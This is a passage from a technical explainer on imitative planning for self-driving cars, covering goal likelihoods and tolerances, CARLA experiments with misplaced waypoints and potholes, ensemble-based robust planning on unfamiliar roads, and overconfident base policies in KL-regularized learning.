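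Points, line segments and regions are hard constraints. The goal likelihood is 1 if the last position lies in the permitted set and 0 otherwise. Because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, a plan that ends outside the set is ruled out, however typical it is of experts. The constraint applies only to the last position, and the learned density alone keeps the car on the road before that.

Gradient ascent can't handle such a constraint directly. A plan that misses the permitted set by a metre scores the same as one that misses by a kilometre, so the gradient gives no direction to move in. Rhinehart and colleagues avoid this by searching over the first 39 positions and calculating the last one with a formula. Given the earlier positions, the last position follows a single bell curve, and its highest point within the permitted set is easy to find.

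For a line segment from a to b, let μ be the model's predicted end position. If the model is equally uncertain in every direction, the best end point is the point of the segment closest to μ:

u = (b − a) · (μ − a) / |b − a|²

end = a + u(b − a)

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The value u is the fraction of the way from a to b. The planner uses 0 if u is below 0 and 1 if u is above 1.

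Suppose the first coordinate is metres ahead of the car and the second is metres to its left. The segment runs from a = (15, 1) to b = (25, 1), and the predicted end μ is (20, 0). Then b − a is (10, 0) and μ − a is (5, −1), so u = 50/100 = 0.5 and the chosen end is (20, 1). If μ were (30, 0), u would be 1.5, and the planner would choose b.

The full formula also allows the uncertainty to differ by direction. Suppose the variance is 4 along the road and 1 across it, and the covariance is 1, so cars that end further left also tend to end further ahead. The best end point then moves to (21, 1).

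If the spread of the last step is 0.1 metres, ending a metre away from the prediction lowers the log density by 50. The search can avoid most of that loss by bending the earlier part of the plan to the left, which moves the predicted end towards the segment, so the car doesn't have to jump a metre sideways at the last moment. For a polygon, the planner uses the predicted end if that point is already inside, and otherwise applies the line-segment formula to the edges.

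Hard constraints have no tolerance to tune, but the permitted set must include somewhere an expert might go. If the only permitted endpoint is on the pavement, every plan that meets the constraint ends there. When Rhinehart and colleagues used points or line segments, they added the car's current position to the set so that the car could stop.

### Soft goals and the tolerance

A Gaussian goal encourages the car to end near a position without forcing it to. Apart from a constant, its log-likelihood is

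−d² / 2ε

where d is the distance between the end of the plan and the goal, and ε is the tolerance, in square metres. An expert-like plan that stops short can beat an untypical plan that arrives exactly. This helps when the goal is badly placed, but someone has to choose ε.

In the junction example, waiting for the oncoming car gains 5 metres in four seconds and cutting the corner gains 20. If the goal is where cutting the corner ends, waiting misses it by 15 metres. With ε equal to 100, this miss lowers the log-likelihood by 1.1, and the planner waits if the density of waiting is at least three times that of cutting the corner. With ε equal to 1, the miss lowers the log-likelihood by 112.5, and the density of waiting would have to be about 10⁴⁹ times higher. A goal that is too strict can therefore cause the same bad driving as a badly weighted reward.

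A mixture with closely spaced components reduces this problem. Rhinehart and colleagues placed the waypoints for their soft goals every 2 metres along the route and used the first 20. A car that waits after 5 metres is then about as close to a waypoint as one that goes 20 metres, so the goal determines which road the car takes and the learned density largely determines how far along it the car should go.

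But a goal that is satisfied anywhere on the road gives the car little reason to move. One variant of the system therefore removed waypoints less than 5 metres away when the light was green, to encourage the car to set off, and those more than 5 metres away when it was red. This is a hand-written traffic rule, placed in the goal instead of a reward. It improved stopping at red lights, which the car already did well, but otherwise made little difference.

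The researchers also tuned ε by hand, once for each of three sets of experiments. Rhinehart describes multiplying it by 0.2 when the density too often outweighed the goal and by 5 when the goal too often outweighed the density. For a plan that misses by 2 metres, starting from ε = 1, the first change raises the penalty from 2 to 10 and the second lowers it to 0.4. Knox and colleagues criticised the same trial-and-error method in reward design, though here there is only one number to adjust.

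The user can add a penalty for something the experts never encountered, such as a pothole. The planner subtracts a plan's total penalty from its log density, so a plan with a penalty of 4.6 has to be about 100 times as probable under the model as a plan without one to score equally well. The user still has to decide whether hitting a pothole deserves a penalty of 4.6 or 460, and too large a penalty could send the car into the opposite lane.

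### What moves out of the reward

For comparison, Rhinehart and colleagues built a planner with an ordinary dynamics model, a network that predicted the car's next position from its last four positions and an action. The planner searched 20 steps ahead, trying five steering angles at each step with a fixed throttle, and kept the 50 positions closest to the waypoint. It located obstacles from the laser scan and enlarged each one by 1.5 metres on every side to allow for the car's size.

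This planner needed a hand-written cost. The cost of a plan was its final distance from the waypoint in metres, plus 1.5 for each step spent within a metre of an obstacle, 0.75 for each step between one and two metres away, and a term for acceleration. Four steps within a metre of an obstacle therefore added 6 to the cost, as much as finishing 6 metres further from the waypoint. The cost had no term for lane lines, so the planner was not penalised for driving on the wrong side of an empty road.

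The imitative planner doesn't need any of these weights for ordinary driving. The density reflects the experts' distance from obstacles, position in the lane, speed in bends and response to red lights, as well as how they trade these off against each other. Omitting a rule about lane lines does no harm if the experts kept to their lanes and the sensors show enough of the road for the network to learn where the lanes are.

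The user still has to supply a destination, a way of converting the route into goals, a tolerance if the goals are soft, and costs for new hazards. Someone also has to choose the experts and the sensors. These choices can be wrong, but most concern where the car should go, which is much easier to specify than how to drive.

The drawback is that an imitative model, unlike a dynamics model, combines what a car can do with what experts choose to do. It gives a hard swerve a low probability density whether the swerve is impossible, dangerous or merely rare. The flow also has no separate actions. It treats each planned position as one the car will reach, so the low-level controller has to get the car there on wet roads as well as dry ones.

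### Plans that depend on other drivers

The original planner also has no explicit model of how other drivers will react. Other cars appear in the laser scan, and the density reflects how experts usually behave around them. But each plan is a fixed list of positions, so it can't depend on whether an oncoming driver gives way.

In *PRECOG*, Rhinehart and colleagues extended the flow to several vehicles. Each vehicle has its own noise, and its next position depends on the earlier positions of all of them. The planner can choose only its own car's noise, so it draws the other drivers' noise at random and looks for the noise for its own car that gives the best average total. Because the density covers every vehicle's movements, it discourages plans that would put other drivers in unusual situations. The experiments used these plans only for prediction, not to drive a car.

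Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, used the same idea for control. They noticed that the same list of noise values can produce different positions, because the flow computes each position from what the other vehicles have done so far. With the same noise, the car can turn left if the oncoming driver slows down and wait if the driver keeps going. Choosing the noise therefore means choosing a policy, and the planner can take into account what creeping into the junction will reveal about the other driver.

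They compared this with two simpler planners for scenes with several vehicles. The first picks one fixed path for its own car, which must be safe whatever the other driver does, so it waits outside the junction. The second picks the best path for both cars, as if it controlled the other driver, and turns, assuming the other car will give way. Their planner also accepts hard constraints on the movements of all the vehicles together, such as a minimum distance between them, and represents a violation by a large negative number instead of minus infinity.

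In simulated left turns across the path of an oncoming car, the new planner matched an expert's speed without a near-collision in 28 of 30 attempts, while a single-vehicle imitative planner did so in 16. Some of the demonstrated turns were deliberately risky. The single-vehicle planner could not rule out such turns with a constraint on the distance between the cars, because it did not predict where the other car would be.

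## What the planner did with good goals, wrong goals and new costs

In experiments published between 2018 and 2020, Rhinehart and colleagues tested the original single-vehicle planner in CARLA. All the demonstrations came from Town01, a suburban map with 2.9 km of road. They tested the planner there and in Town02, a map with 1.4 km of road that was not used in training. In each test, the car started at a random place and had to drive to the furthest point on the road network. A trip counted as a success if the car arrived without hitting anything.

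The expert in these experiments was a program, the basic hand-written controller described in *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017). It keeps the simulator's vehicles in their lanes, makes them follow traffic lights and speed limits, and determines what they do at junctions. The results therefore show how well a model can recover the behaviour of a program that follows fixed rules. Human drivers are less consistent, so a model of human driving would have to cover a wider range of behaviour.

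### Empty streets

The first tests had no other traffic, and each method made ten trips in each town. Waypoints alone evidently don't give a controller enough information to drive well. A simple controller that steered straight at waypoints 20 metres away completed none of its trips in Town01 and two in Town02, because it cut corners at junctions.

A cloned network completed five trips in Town01 and two in Town02. It learned from the same demonstrations as the imitative model, used the same sensors and had nearly the same design, with the waypoint as an extra input. But it predicted where the car should be one second later instead of planning a whole path. It steered steadily on straight roads but had trouble at corners, where a good prediction depends on a safe path around the kerb. This comparison comes closest of any in these experiments to isolating the benefit of planning.

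The planner with an ordinary dynamics model completed all ten trips in Town01 but spent 9.3% of the time in the wrong lane. In Town02, it completed seven trips and spent 12.0% of the time in the wrong lane. The imitative planner also completed all ten trips in Town01, and it spent no measurable time in the wrong lane or off the road.

### Driving in traffic

Rhinehart and colleagues then added other vehicles. The table shows their results for soft goals, which used a Gaussian mixture of waypoints 2 metres apart. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Town01.

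| Method | Success, Town01 | Success, Town02 | Red lights run | Time in wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative planner, soft goals | 92% | 100% | 6–12% | under 1% |
| Best earlier imitator | 92% | 66% | 27% and 64% | not reported |
| Dynamics-model planner | 64% | 48% | no term in its cost | 11% and 21% |

The dynamics-model planner followed its cost function. Without a lane term, driving on the wrong side of the road was penalized only when something was in the way, which was often the case. The planner assumed that every other vehicle would keep its current velocity, and the car sometimes wandered into the opposite lane without anticipating an oncoming vehicle.

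This planner was a weak baseline, though. Rhinehart and colleagues report that it could not make out lanes in the laser scan, so a penalty for leaving the lane would have been useless without a map or a lane detector. It also could not plan to brake, because its throttle was fixed. The result shows what can happen when a designer leaves lane-keeping out of a cost function, but it is little evidence of how a planner with lane information and a carefully written cost function would have done. The autopilot that supplied the demonstrations shows that hand-written rules can drive well in this simulator.

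The best earlier imitator was a cloned network from *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019). It matched the imitative planner in Town01 but fell far behind in Town02, even though some differences between the tests favoured it. Its scores of 92% and 66% came from the best of five training runs, on a benchmark whose trips were often shorter and counted as successes if the car arrived in time, even after a collision. On Codevilla and colleagues' own stricter benchmark, where any substantial collision ended the trip, the network's success rate in moderate traffic was 83% in Town01 and 49% in Town02.

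Other differences favoured the imitative planner. The cloned network drove from a camera image, its own speed and a turn command, while the imitative planner had a laser scan and received the state of the traffic light directly from the simulator. The buildings and shadows in Town02 look different to a camera, but they affect a laser scan much less because it records shapes. The 66% is also an unreliable measure of how well the network drives in a new town, because the same network scored 90% in Town02 with new weather, which should have been harder.

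The red-light figures for the cloned network are even less comparable because they come from two versions of it. A version trained on 100 hours of driving ran 27% of red lights in Town01, and a version trained on 10 hours ran 64% in Town02 with new weather. With the test conditions swapped, the 100-hour version ran 78% in Town02 and the 10-hour version ran 47% in Town01. Both versions also had to recognise the lights in the camera image.

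In 2017, Codevilla and colleagues trained a still earlier network on recordings of a human driver who tried to avoid collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. The network copied this behavior and ran more than 80% of red lights in both towns.

Success rates that ignore red lights can make driving look much better than it is. *SAM* (2019) introduced a test in which a trip fails if the car crashes, runs a red light or leaves the road. The best earlier imitator passed on only 6% of trips. The imitative planner's red-light violation rate was low, at 6% to 12%, but violations add up over a trip. If a car has a 12% chance of running each red light, independent of the others, it will obey all five red lights on a trip only about 53% of the time.

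Town02 was also a fairly easy test of driving in an unfamiliar town. It is a smaller suburban map with the same kind of traffic and shorter trips, which may be why the imitative planner did better there than in the town it had learned from. Codevilla and colleagues note that the original CARLA benchmark mostly tests lane-keeping and right-angled turns. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls work in the two towns basic or intermediate, and newer benchmarks, such as one used in *LEAD* (2025), cover all twelve of CARLA's towns. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) retested the planner on hills, roundabouts and unusual turns.

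### Why hard goals ran more red lights

Rhinehart and colleagues used the same traffic to test three kinds of hard goal, which forced the plan to end on a waypoint, on a stretch of the route or inside a region around it. The car ran 26% to 56% of red lights with these goals and 6% to 12% with soft goals. The learned model was the same in every case and always received the state of the light, so the difference came from the goals.

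Requiring a plan to end at one of a set of permitted points can make a car run a red light. In an invented example, a car is moving at 10 metres per second, the stop line is 15 metres ahead and the nearest waypoint is 20 metres ahead. The plan may end at that waypoint, at one beyond it or at the car's current position, but a moving car can't end at its current position without reversing. A plan that stops at the line ends 5 metres short of the nearest waypoint, so the planner must reject it, however highly the model scores it. With soft goals every 2 metres, the same plan would end within a metre of a waypoint and its score would barely drop.

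This explanation is less convincing for goals defined as stretches of route or as regions, which let the car stop between waypoints. The comparison also changed both the type of goal and the spacing of the waypoints. The hard goals used the route planner's waypoints unchanged, while the soft goals used extra waypoints to give one every 2 metres. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the closer spacing.

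The hand-written rule that removes waypoints based on the colour of the traffic light reduced red-light violations further, because the goal was no longer on the far side of a junction the car should not enter.

### How far a wrong goal can pull the car

A route planner with a poor map might put its waypoints in the oncoming lane. Whether the car follows them depends on how sharply the learned density drops outside its own lane and how much tolerance the goal allows.

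Let x be the car's sideways distance, in metres, from the centre of its lane at the end of the plan. Suppose that the density over x is a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 0.09 square metres, so experts are typically within about 30 centimetres of the centre. The goal is 3.5 metres away, in the middle of the oncoming lane, and its tolerance is ε, the variance of the goal's own bell curve. Leaving out constants, the planner looks for the x that maximises

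−x² / (2 × 0.09) − (3.5 − x)² / 2ε

The first term pulls the plan towards the lane centre and the second towards the goal. The pulls balance at

x = 3.5 × 0.09 / (0.09 + ε)

If ε is also 0.09, the plan ends halfway between the two, 1.75 metres off centre, and the car straddles the lane line. If ε is 9, the plan ends about 3.5 centimetres off centre, which a passenger would not notice.

A tolerance of 9 is still strict enough to direct the car at a junction. Suppose the left-hand and right-hand roads put the end of the plan 20 metres apart. Taking the wrong road lowers the goal log-likelihood by 20² / 18, or about 22, so the planner would prefer it only if the density of that turn were several billion times higher. The goal therefore strongly influences which road the car takes, while having little effect on its position within that road.

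The density learned from expert driving helps when waypoints are slightly misplaced, but it does not protect against a waypoint on the wrong road. Experts turn both left and right at the same junction, so the density does not favour the turn the passenger wanted, and the car will take the wrong turn competently.

The density can also keep the car from reaching a correct waypoint. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, the opposite lane is clear, and the route planner deliberately puts its waypoint there. If no expert in the recordings ever crossed the line, the calculation is the same as before, and a tolerance of 9 leaves the car behind the lorry, 3.5 centimetres off centre.

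Recordings of experts overtaking would help, because the density would then have a second, smaller peak in the opposite lane. Suppose that peak is 1% as high as the one for waiting, which lowers the overtaking plan's score by 4.6 in log density, and ignore how far each plan gets along the road. Waiting misses the goal by 3.5 metres sideways. With the tolerance ε equal to 9, that miss lowers the waiting plan's score by only 0.7, so the car waits. With ε equal to 1, it lowers the score by 6.1, so the car overtakes. On an ordinary road with no second peak, an ε of 1 would let a mistaken waypoint pull the car only about 30 centimetres off centre. A single value of ε can therefore suit both cases, but only if the demonstrations include overtaking. The ones in these experiments did not, since Rhinehart and colleagues say that their expert never drove on the wrong side of the road.

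### Waypoints in the wrong lane

Rhinehart and colleagues tested this by moving all the waypoints to the wrong side of the road. The car completed all ten trips in Town01, with 0.3% of the time in the wrong lane, and seven of ten in Town02, with 3.2%. On the same empty streets, the dynamics-model planner had spent 9.3% of the time in the wrong lane in Town01 and 12.0% in Town02, even with waypoints on the correct side.

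Every waypoint was wrong and the car still mostly kept to its lane, which is good evidence that the learned density can override a bad goal. But ten trips per town give only a rough estimate of the car's reliability. A car that fails one trip in four would complete ten in a row about 6% of the time, and seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

The researchers also knew what was wrong with the waypoints. For this experiment, they raised the tolerance to account for the unreliable waypoints and tuned it until the car drove well. A car on the road would have to use one tolerance for both good and bad waypoints, or detect that its map was wrong. The test also had no traffic, so the few moments in the wrong lane had no consequences.

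Later imitation-learning methods don't necessarily share this resistance to misplaced goals. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found that nearly all the leading methods on CARLA had a strong bias towards following the target point. This bias helps a car that has drifted sideways get back to its route, which makes up for one of cloning's main weaknesses. But it would presumably work against the car if the target point were in the wrong lane.

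### Decoys and wide regions

In another test, half of the waypoints were decoys. Rhinehart and colleagues made each decoy by moving a good waypoint at random, with a standard deviation of 8 metres. The planner had all the waypoints in one mixture and no indication of which were good. The car completed 70% of its trips in Town01 and 50% in Town02.

The planner rejects most decoys because they land on a pavement, a building or somewhere else experts don't drive, where the density is low. At a junction, however, a decoy may land on a drivable road that isn't on the route. Driving down either road is then typical of experts, and both roads have a waypoint, so the planner has no way to distinguish the one the passenger wants. Rhinehart and colleagues report that such decoys temporarily confused the planner.

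In an early version of the experiment, the planner failed on about half its trips even though it got through more than 99% of its planning rounds without a failure, because each trip needed so many rounds. It had four successes in Town01 and five in Town02. In Town01, successful trips took an average of 158 rounds, and failed trips ended after an average of 38. The ten Town01 trips contained about 858 rounds and six failures, or one failure every 143 rounds. In Town02, there was one failure every 110 rounds.

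Vague goals caused trouble, as false ones did. The ordinary region goals were strips extending 1 metre to either side of the route. When Rhinehart and colleagues used 8-metre regions instead, which took in more than the car's own lane, the success rate was only 48%. Their pictures of plans to wide regions show the car staying in its lane, as expected from the density. But completing a trip takes more than staying in lane, and a region that accepts many end points gives the planner less guidance about where to go next.

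### Adding potholes after training

The pothole test is the clearest example of changing the goal without retraining. Rhinehart and colleagues placed imaginary potholes 2 metres wide on the right-hand side of the lane, about 15 metres before each waypoint. The recordings contained no potholes and the laser scan did not show the imaginary ones, so the planner depended on a map of costs that the researchers supplied during the drive.

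Adding the pothole cost reduced the number of potholes the car hit in Town01 from 177 of 230 (77%) to 10 (4%). The improvement was smaller in Town02, the unfamiliar town, where the number fell from 82 of 154 (53%) to 35 (23%).

The car avoided the potholes by driving closer to the centre line, and it occasionally entered the opposite lane. Its time in the wrong lane rose from 0.06% to 1.53% in Town01 and from 1.03% to 1.53% in Town02. It completed nine of ten trips in Town01 with or without the pothole cost. In Town02 its completed trips fell from eight to seven, which is too small a difference to mean much.

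Swerving slightly over the line is a sensible way to miss a pothole on an empty road, and a strict rule against crossing the line would have prevented it. But these streets had no oncoming cars, so the test can't show whether the planner would hit a pothole to avoid a collision, which would depend on the size of the pothole cost. Rhinehart and colleagues gave each pothole a starting cost of 1,000 before spreading and smoothing it over the map. The plans chosen in their traffic experiments had an average log density of about 104. If the planner used a pothole cost near its original size, avoiding a pothole could outweigh nearly everything the model had learned about good driving.

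A user who added costs for potholes, puddles and roadworks at once would have to balance them against one another and against the density.

### Recognising a bad plan

Rhinehart and colleagues also measured how well bad plans can be detected from their scores, using 1,650 held-out recorded scenes. They made plans to three kinds of waypoint and called a plan reliable if its total score was above a threshold, set one standard deviation below the average score of plans to places the expert had gone.

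| Waypoint | Plans the test called reliable |
|---|---|
| Where the expert really went | 89.4% |
| 20 metres ahead on the planned route | 73.8% |
| The same, moved 2.5 metres off the road | 2.5% |

With equal numbers of waypoints from the first and last rows, the test detected 97.5% of the bad plans (recall), and 90.2% of its warnings were correct (precision).

The precision depends heavily on that equal mixture. If only one waypoint in 100 were off the road, then among 10,000 waypoints the test would catch about 98 of the 100 bad ones, but it would also flag 10.6% of the 9,900 good ones, or about 1,050. Only about one warning in twelve would be correct. The middle row is more worrying for everyday use, because the test rejected 26% of waypoints from the ordinary route, so a car that stopped at every warning would stop far too often.

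Rhinehart and colleagues call their threshold simple and say it could be calibrated more carefully. A lower threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more bad plans. No threshold would detect a waypoint on the wrong road, because a well-driven wrong turn has a high density and ends at that waypoint.

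## When the scene is unlike the demonstrations

The 1,650 scenes in that test resembled the ones the model had learned from. On a kind of road missing from the recordings, the model can give a dangerous plan a high density, and the planner may then choose that plan over a safe one.

### What the recordings leave open

In the recorded scenes, training raises the probability density of the experts' trajectories and lowers that of others. In an unrecorded scene, the density still has to be high somewhere, but the recordings don't determine where. That depends on how the network happens to generalise from other scenes.

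Suppose all the recordings come from a town where roads meet at right angles, and the car comes to its first roundabout. Drivers in the recordings usually went straight when the road continued ahead, as it does here beyond the roundabout, so the network may assign a high probability density to driving straight over the central island.

Such a plan can even score higher than a good plan on a familiar road, because the density does not account for how unusual the scene is. If the network happens to predict spreads half as large for each step in the new scene, the log density of the path at their centre rises by 80 × ln 2, or about 55.

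### Why the search makes errors worse

A planner that maximises the density tends to choose plans whose scores the model has overestimated. Suppose 1,000 poor plans should each score 0 and one sensible plan should score 10. In a familiar scene, the model's errors on the poor plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring poor plan gets about 1.6, so the planner chooses the sensible one. In an unfamiliar scene, the standard deviation is 5. The poor plans still average 0, but the highest score among them is about 16, so the planner chooses a poor plan.

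The learned density is a proxy reward, so a more thorough search can exploit its errors, just as it can exploit errors in a badly written formula. Gradient ascent can reach far more than 1,000 plans, although similar plans tend to have similar scoring errors. A better search may therefore choose a plan that scores higher but produces worse driving.

### Comparing several models

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* proposes robust imitative planning, which replaces the single model with an ensemble. Filos and colleagues train each model from different random starting values and on a different random sample of the demonstrations. The models should give similar densities in familiar scenes, because they have all learned from similar examples, but their errors are more likely to differ in an unfamiliar scene.

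In an invented example, the car must cross a roundabout where traffic circulates anticlockwise. Three plans meet the goal equally well, so the choice between them depends only on their log densities.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | 100 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Left, against the traffic | 45 | 105 | 60 | 70 | 45 |
| Right, around the island | 85 | 80 | 90 | 85 | 80 |

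A planner that used only Model 1 would drive over the island, and one that used only Model 2 would turn into the oncoming traffic. Filos and colleagues tested two ways of combining the scores. The average rule looks for the trajectory s with the largest value of

(1/K) × [log q₁(s | φ) + … + log q_K(s | φ)] + log p(G | s, φ)

where K is the number of models. The worst-case rule uses the lowest of the K log densities instead of their average:

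min[log q₁(s | φ), …, log q_K(s | φ)] + log p(G | s, φ)

Both rules choose to go right, around the island.

The two rules can select different plans. If Model 1 scored the island plan at 150 instead of 100, its average would rise to about 87 and the average rule would select it. The worst-case rule would not, because the plan's lowest score would still be 40. But the worst-case rule can fail when one model wrongly gives a good plan a low score. If Model 2 scored the correct route at 42 instead of 80, the worst-case rule would select the left turn against the traffic, while the average rule would still select going right. Filos and colleagues mention a compromise that uses the lowest-scoring part of the ensemble instead of only the lowest score.

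Suppose three models score the 1,000 poor plans with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5. Averaging the three scores for each plan lowers the highest score among the poor plans from about 16 to about 9, and taking the lowest of the three lowers it to about 7. The sensible plan wins under either rule, provided all three models score it correctly at 10. If the models all make the same errors, the highest score among the poor plans is still about 16.

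### Roundabouts, hills and unusual turns

Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator, to test the method. They trained every planner on recordings of CARLA's autopilot in Town01, then tested it on roads with features that town lacks, such as roundabouts, hills and turns that are not right angles. A drive counted as a success if the car reached its destination without breaking a traffic rule or having an accident.

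| Task | Drives | Single model | Average rule | Worst-case rule | Best-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 70 | 74% | 84% | 87% | 69% |
| Hills | 40 | 70% | 98% | 88% | 75% |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20% | 38% | 42% | 6% |
| Busy town | 110 | 47% | 65% | 63% | 51% |

The best-case rule, included for comparison, gives each plan the highest score from any model, so it can choose a dangerous plan if just one model overrates it. On roundabouts it succeeded in just 6% of drives, as one would expect if the search exploits errors in the density. But on hills and in the busy town it did slightly better than the single model, so the evidence is mixed.

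The worst-case rule beat the single model on all four tasks, but the individual gains are uncertain. On roundabouts, the gain of 22 percentage points is about twice its standard error, if the two results are independent. The other three gains are each about one standard error or less. The single model's roundabout score is "almost 0%" in the paper's text but 20% in its results table, with a standard error of 9 points. The table is the better source because it reports the measurements directly.

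The single imitative model, which used one learned density, succeeded in 20% of drives on roundabouts, the same as behaviour cloning with a version of Codevilla and colleagues' command-following network. The behaviour-cloning network did slightly worse than the single imitative model on abnormal turns and hills, and much worse in the busy town, where it succeeded in 5% of drives. The ensemble did better than both on roundabouts, but it still failed in more than half of its drives.

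Filos and colleagues tried restricting the search to familiar kinds of path. They grouped the expert's four-second trajectories by shape, kept 64 representative ones, and let the planner choose only among those. This was 20 times as fast as gradient ascent and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but it was noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. One likely reason is that a path round a roundabout may not resemble any of the 64.

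Filos and colleagues also tested the models' predictions on nuScenes, a set of recordings of real traffic. The worst-case rule reduced the average error in the final predicted position from 8.2 to 7.5 metres in Boston and from 8.9 to 8.1 metres in Singapore. They could not control how the benchmark split its scenes between training and testing, so these results show better prediction on new recordings but not necessarily on unfamiliar kinds of road.

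### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

An ensemble can also warn that a scene is unfamiliar. Filos and colleagues measure disagreement by the variance of a plan's log density across the models:

u(s) = (1/K) × [(log q₁ − m)² + … + (log q_K − m)²]

where m is the average of the K log densities. In the invented example, the variance is 600 for the plan over the island, 650 for the left turn and about 17 for the correct route. Unlike the log density itself, this measure doesn't depend on the units, because changing them shifts every model's log density by the same amount.

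For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the signal four seconds before the crash, an interval they took from research on drivers' reaction times. Disagreement within the ensemble gave a usable warning, but the single model's log density did not.

The earlier test, in which Rhinehart and colleagues used a plan's score to detect 97.5% of bad plans, looked for a different problem. Its waypoints were off the road but its scenes were familiar, so the model could score a plan that left the road as untypical. Before a crash on an unfamiliar road, the model's density may be wrong. The planner also searches for a plan with a high score, so a high score is partly a result of that search.

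A car would benefit from both checks. A low score in a familiar scene suggests that the goal is bad, while strong disagreement among the models suggests that the scores are unreliable. Neither check catches an error that every model shares. For instance, if all the recordings come from dry roads and the sensors don't detect ice, all the models may give a good score to a speed that is much too high.

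### Handing over to an expert

Filos and colleagues developed an adaptive version of their planner so that the car could act on a warning. It works out its best plan as usual, then checks the variance of that plan's log density. If the variance is above a threshold, the system requests a demonstration from an expert. The car follows the expert's trajectory, and the system adds the demonstration to its data and updates the models.

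Like DAgger, this approach collects demonstrations in situations the trained system gets into, but it asks for them only when the models disagree. With a threshold of 100 in the roundabout example, the car would carry out the correct plan without help, because that plan's variance is only 17. If the best available plan had a variance of 300, the car would ask for help.

CARLA's autopilot was the expert in the tests. On the tasks where the ensemble had done worst, the success rate rose with the number of new demonstrations. Filos and colleagues warn that the method may need many demonstrations and that learning new roads may make the models forget old ones, but they did not try to solve either problem.

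Filos and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from validation data, so that the system misses no more than a set share of dangerous cases. The system will stay within that limit only if future dangers resemble those in the validation data, which is hard to ensure for scenes nobody anticipated. A low threshold also means more false alarms. The autopilot can take over instantly, but a human may need several seconds to understand the situation, and a driverless taxi may have nobody to ask. They also mention switching to a safe fallback policy instead, but that policy has to work in the unfamiliar scene too. Stopping, for example, is usually safe on a quiet street but not in a fast lane.

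### Learned policies that become too certain

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found a related fault in methods that combine demonstrations with a reward. These methods first clone a base policy from the demonstrations, then train a new policy to earn a high reward while staying close to it. At each step, the new policy π earns

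reward − α × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the base policy and α sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far π departs from π₀, based on the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give to each action.

The base policy is usually a network that outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve over actions. In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, Rudner and colleagues found that the variance was small near the expert's trajectories and fell almost to zero elsewhere. It should be large far from the demonstrations, because the network has no evidence there about what the expert would do. But maximum-likelihood training rewards a good fit to the demonstrations and doesn't require the variance to grow in other states.

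A small variance makes the penalty enormous. For two bell curves, the KL divergence is

ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + d²) / 2σ₀² − 1/2

where σ and σ₀ are the spreads of the new and base policies, and d is the difference between their means. Suppose the new policy steers 2 degrees away from the base policy's choice, with a spread of 1 degree. If the base policy's spread is also 1 degree, the divergence is 2. If that spread is only 0.1 degrees, the divergence is about 247.

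The new policy is therefore pushed hardest to copy the base policy in states where the base policy is based on the least evidence. Training can also become unstable, because the pull towards the base policy's mean is proportional to d/σ₀². Reducing the spread σ₀ to a tenth makes this pull 100 times as strong.

Rudner and colleagues gave a base policy fixed means that earned 60% of the best possible performance, then changed only its variance. As they reduced the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalties and gradients grew sharply, and learning became unstable or slower. At even lower variances, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

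Rewarding the base policy for uncertainty during training did not prevent the collapse, and neither did combining several networks. Setting a minimum variance keeps the penalty finite but doesn't make the variance larger in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. The cloned policies in these experiments already had a minimum of about 0.01.

Rudner and colleagues solved this by replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that makes predictions by comparing a new state with the recorded ones. Near the recordings, its predictions follow the expert and its variance is small. Further away, the variance rises towards a preset level, so the penalty weakens and the new policy is free to explore.

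In one version of the door task, all the base policies had the same means, which opened the door about 80% of the time, and differed only in how their variances were estimated. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, the trained policy succeeded at most 20% of the time. With variances from the Gaussian process, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

Ensembles can fail here and still succeed on CARNOVEL because the two methods use them differently. Rudner and colleagues needed the ensemble's predicted variance to be large in unfamiliar states, while Filos and colleagues needed only a difference between the models' scores, which overconfidence can increase. Suppose two models predict positions 1 metre apart. If each has a spread of 0.1 metres, the log density of the first model's prediction is 50 lower under the second model than under the first. With spreads of 0.01 metres,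 it is 5,000 lower. Overconfident models can therefore still give a strong warning, as long as they are confident in different predictions.

A Gaussian process would be harder to use for driving. The door task describes each state with 39 numbers, while the laser-scan grid in Rhinehart and colleagues' system has 40,000 cells, and it is hard to define when two such grids are similar. Training time also rises with the amount of data. In a simulated running task, a round of training took 16 seconds with 1,000 recorded steps and 47 seconds with 15,000, while a neural network took 12 seconds in both cases. Rudner and colleagues tested only on simulated locomotion and hand tasks, and they name learning from images as a subject for further research.

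### Closed lanes on California freeways

Cars in commercial service also encounter rare scenes. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade on Interstate 280. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

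Rivers reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The company says none of them caused a collision or injury.

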